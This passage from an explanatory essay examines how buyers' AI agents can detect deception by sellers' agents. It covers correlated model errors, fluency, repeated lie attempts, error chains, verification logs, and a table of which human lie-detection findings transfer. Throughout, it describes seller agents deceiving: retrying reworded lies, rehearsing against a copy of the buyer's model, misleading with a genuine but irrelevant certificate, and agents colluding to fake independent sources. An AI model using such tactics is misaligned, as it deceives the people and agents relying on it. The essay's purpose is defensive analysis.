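At *s* = 0.9, agreement from a second and third copy raises the chance that the answer is right only from 80% to 81%. Adding more copies doesn't help and can make agreement less informative. At *s* = 0.5, the chance is 82% when ten copies all agree, which is lower than when three do. Ten independent agents would all be right only about 11% of the time, so complete agreement among ten copies is mostly evidence that they have something in common.

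The value of *s* is invented, but real models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two closely related models from Meta gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Models agreed more on their errors when they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so a second opinion from another strong model may be less independent than it seems.

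Some of this agreement is harmless. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and on 160 of them every model's answer was marked wrong. On seven of those 160, at least 36 models chose the same answer. In six of the seven cases that shared answer was right, because the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct.

Pairs of models also differ in how often they share errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares four pairs on difficult science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer between 2.1% and 46.5% of the time, depending on the pair. A buyer who wants independent judges should therefore measure how often the models make the same mistakes, rather than just choose different brands.

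Judges that reason independently can still depend on the same faulty evidence. If three agents consult the same misdated invoice, they will all report the wrong date. *Symposium* (2026) describes a system in which AI scientist agents link each claim to its evidence, so a reader can more easily notice when two claims rest on the same source. Such links would help the buyer's agent count how many separate sources support a claim instead of how many messages repeat it.

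### Details that cost nothing to invent

Human liars tend to give fewer details and slip up on unexpected questions, perhaps because inventing a story takes effort and each new detail has to fit the others.

A language model can write an invented detail as easily as a true one. It can reread the whole conversation before each answer to keep its story consistent, and asking it to tell the story backwards is unlikely to overload it. Nothing in it corresponds to the guilt and nerves that give some people away.

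Suppose that 80% of honest sellers describe a service in detail, but only 40% of lying sellers do. If one claim in ten is false, a detailed description lowers the chance that the claim is false from 10% to about 5%. If lying sellers use agents that also supply details 80% of the time, the chance stays at 10%.

Inconsistency is also a less reliable sign of deception between AI agents, because an honest agent that keeps no memory between sessions may contradict what it wrote yesterday. A detail that the buyer's agent can check is still useful, regardless of how much effort it took to write.

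Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, proposes that AI systems can get past people's vigilance because they produce signals such as fluency with little effort. This is a hypothesis, not an experimental finding. People who explain a technical subject fluently have usually thought about it, so listeners reasonably treat fluency as a sign of knowledge. A language model is equally fluent whether it is right or wrong. Maynard calls features like this "honest non-signals" because the fluency is real but doesn't indicate knowledge as it would in a person.

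People already discount some claims that take little effort to make, such as an advertiser's claim to be the best. Maynard thinks AI assistants are different because their answers look as if they took effort, address the user's own question, and come with no obvious motive. He speculates that sophisticated users might be more vulnerable, but allows that people may learn to adjust, as they did with advertising.

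His argument concerns people who use helpful assistants, and he sets deliberate manipulation aside. The point about fluency applies equally to a seller's agent, but the point about motive doesn't, because the buyer's agent knows that the seller wants a high price. It's unclear whether a buyer's agent would mistake fluency for knowledge. It has no evolved vigilance for fluency to get past, though it learned from text by people who tend to trust fluent speakers.

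Maynard draws on Sperber and colleagues, but he describes vigilance as looking for reasons to doubt a claim and provisionally accepting it after finding none. This is close to Levine's truth-default, and under either account a listener would accept a fluent, plausible falsehood.

### Trying again until it works

In a typical lie-detection experiment, the sender gets one chance to fool each judge. An agent can try many times, by rewording a claim for the same buyer or by sending it to many buyers at once. If each attempt succeeds independently with chance *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

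1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A buyer's agent that falls for one lie in twenty (*q* = 5%) will fall for at least one of ten lies 40% of the time, and at least one of fifty 92% of the time. To keep its chance of being fooled at least once in fifty lies to 5%, it would have to fall for only about one lie in a thousand.

Real attempts are seldom independent. In the experiment by Pfründer and colleagues, Llama's first rewrite made 54% of the false stories pass as true. If each further attempt had the same independent chance of success, practically all the stories would have passed within ten attempts. Only about 91% did, evidently because some stories were harder to disguise than others. The formula can also underestimate how often deception succeeds, because a deceiver who learns from each failure raises *q*.

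Failed attempts can expose a deceiver if buyers keep track of them. With *q* at 5%, a liar fails 19 times on average before the first success. If buyers recognised even a few of those failures as lies and reported them under one company's name, later buyers would have a warning. But if the seller uses a new name each time, every failure looks like a first offence. A seller who knows which model the buyer's agent runs on may also be able to rehearse on its own copy of that model, where buyers can't see the failures.

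### Mistakes that nobody intended

The standard lie-detection experiment leaves little room for honest error, which may account for many false claims between agents, as the vending-machine simulation suggested.

Levine's defence of believing by default depends on most speakers being honest, but honest speakers can still be wrong. If 95% of sellers' agents report their files faithfully, and 90% of the files are correct, only about 86% of claims are both faithful and correct.

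Errors build up as agents pass claims along. If each agent repeats a claim correctly 98% of the time, the claim survives ten hand-offs intact only about 82% of the time, even if no agent lies. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) proposes that every claim should carry a record of the agents and sources it came through, each graded for reliability. Under this proposal, trust in a claim can't exceed trust in the weakest verified step unless independent evidence supports the claim. This limit is generous, because a chain of ten steps that are each 98% reliable is much less reliable than any one of them. The proposal also grades the chain and the claim separately, since a reliable chain can still deliver a false claim.

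*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2025) models how errors spread among people and language models. Claims become false through gradual drift or fabrication, and true again when their holders correct them or an outsider detects the error. With only drift and self-correction, the network settles at a modest error rate. Even a small chance that someone else reviews each false claim moves the network towards truth.

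A much simpler model shows why outside review helps. Suppose that in each round, 2% of true claims become false, and the holders of false claims correct 18% of them. In the long run, 2 ÷ (2 + 18) = 10% of claims are false. If outsiders correct another 20% of the false claims in each round, the share falls to 2 ÷ (2 + 38) = 5%. The calculation is the same whether the errors began as lies or mistakes.

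The buyer's agent can't rely on a visible motive alone as a trigger for suspicion, because a counterpart can make errors that don't help the seller. It therefore needs to know how accurate the counterpart has been on the subject, as well as how honest.

### Faster checks and complete logs

People usually discover a lie well after hearing it, but an agent can look up a certificate in the middle of a negotiation if the register accepts queries from programs. Cheap lookups also make more claims worth checking. If checking the toolkit claim cost 0.50 instead of 5, it would be worth checking even if only one such claim in a hundred were false.

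Fast lookups also help the seller, whose agent can check the same public register before it answers, so the buyer gains less by holding evidence back. Holding evidence back should therefore work best when the seller's agent can't find that evidence, as with a report from a previous customer.

Agents can also keep every message. A person might forget that the seller first said the service was in March, while the buyer's agent can compare that message with one sent six weeks later. But the log only records what the seller's agent wrote, which may differ from what the mechanic did. A party that controls its own log can also alter it undetected unless someone else holds a signed copy.

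Programs that check claims have a related limit. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) describes a checker that tests whether the support an agent declares for a claim satisfies a fixed set of rules. Passing doesn't establish that the claim is true or the evidence accurate. If the seller's file contains a forged invoice, the claim about the March service could pass.

### Proposals for trust among people and AI systems

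Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, set out what AI agents would need in order to deserve trust as sources of knowledge. They name three properties:

- Competence that others can test, including the ability to keep up with new information and to judge how reliable other agents are.
- Falsifiability, which means presenting a claim so that others could prove it wrong. The agent should be able to give its sources, explain how it weighed conflicting evidence, and state when its conclusion would no longer hold.
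- Virtuous behaviour, such as truthfulness, admitting the limits of its knowledge, and revising its beliefs.

Marchal and colleagues also want infrastructure around the agents. Each agent would carry a signed credential, and signed records would show where content came from. When one agent queried another, a standardized log would record the query, its purpose, the answer, and a summary of how the second agent reached it. If two trustworthy agents disagreed, a third "verifier" agent could examine their logs and decide between them. For people, they propose "knowledge sanctuaries", which are protected collections of human-vetted knowledge, and better education in questioning AI output.

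Marchal and colleagues' proposals are untested, and they suit an agent that serves the listener more than one that represents the other side. One proposal is to train agents with a penalty for reaching a goal by misleading others, but a seller may prefer an agent without such training. Falsifiability is more useful to a buyer because it gives the buyer something to check, though Marchal and colleagues concede that a model's stated reasoning may be a justification made up afterwards.

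If the verifier agent runs on the same model as one of the agents in dispute, their errors may be correlated. The verifier may then repeat that agent's mistake and appear to confirm it. Marchal and colleagues themselves warn that agents could collude to produce content that seems to come from several independent sources.

Moldoveanu and Baum (2026), in *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, assume that speakers have reasons to mislead, since they can gain by distorting, inventing, or omitting information, or by keeping it vague. Public claims rest on chains of testimony, inference, certification by institutions, and unspoken trust. Moldoveanu and Baum argue that the problem to explain is how speakers exploit the commitments that normally make a claim trustworthy, which ideas such as echo chambers and the spread of misinformation don't capture.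 They outline ways to audit the chain behind a claim and to repair breaches of trust.

A seller could present a genuine dealer's certificate that covers a different class of machine. Every signature check would pass, and the seller would deceive by leaving the buyer to assume that the certificate covers the machine on sale.

### Which findings transfer

| Human finding | Condition it depends on | Does it transfer to agents? |
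|---|---|---|
| Listeners who judge only a message or its delivery detect lies poorly | Lies leave few reliable traces there | Fully |
| Outside evidence exposes false claims | The speaker doesn't control the source | Fully |
| Believing by default is usually right | Most speakers are honest, and honest speakers are usually correct | Partly: honest errors count too, and markets differ |
| Reputation discourages lying | Others can recognise the liar later, and whoever chose to lie pays the penalty | Partly: the agent's identity must lead to a lasting company |
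| Several witnesses are better than one | They make different mistakes | Partly: copies of one model add little |
| Holding evidence back exposes liars | The speaker doesn't know what the listener has found | Partly: the seller's agent can search public records |
| A motive to lie is a reason for doubt | False claims tend to benefit the speaker | Partly: many errors benefit nobody |
| Guilt and nerves give some liars away | Lying disturbs the speaker in ways that show | Not |
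| Liars give fewer details and slip up on unexpected questions | Inventing a consistent story takes effort | Not |
| Accuracy on single messages shows how often a liar will succeed | Each liar gets one attempt | Not |
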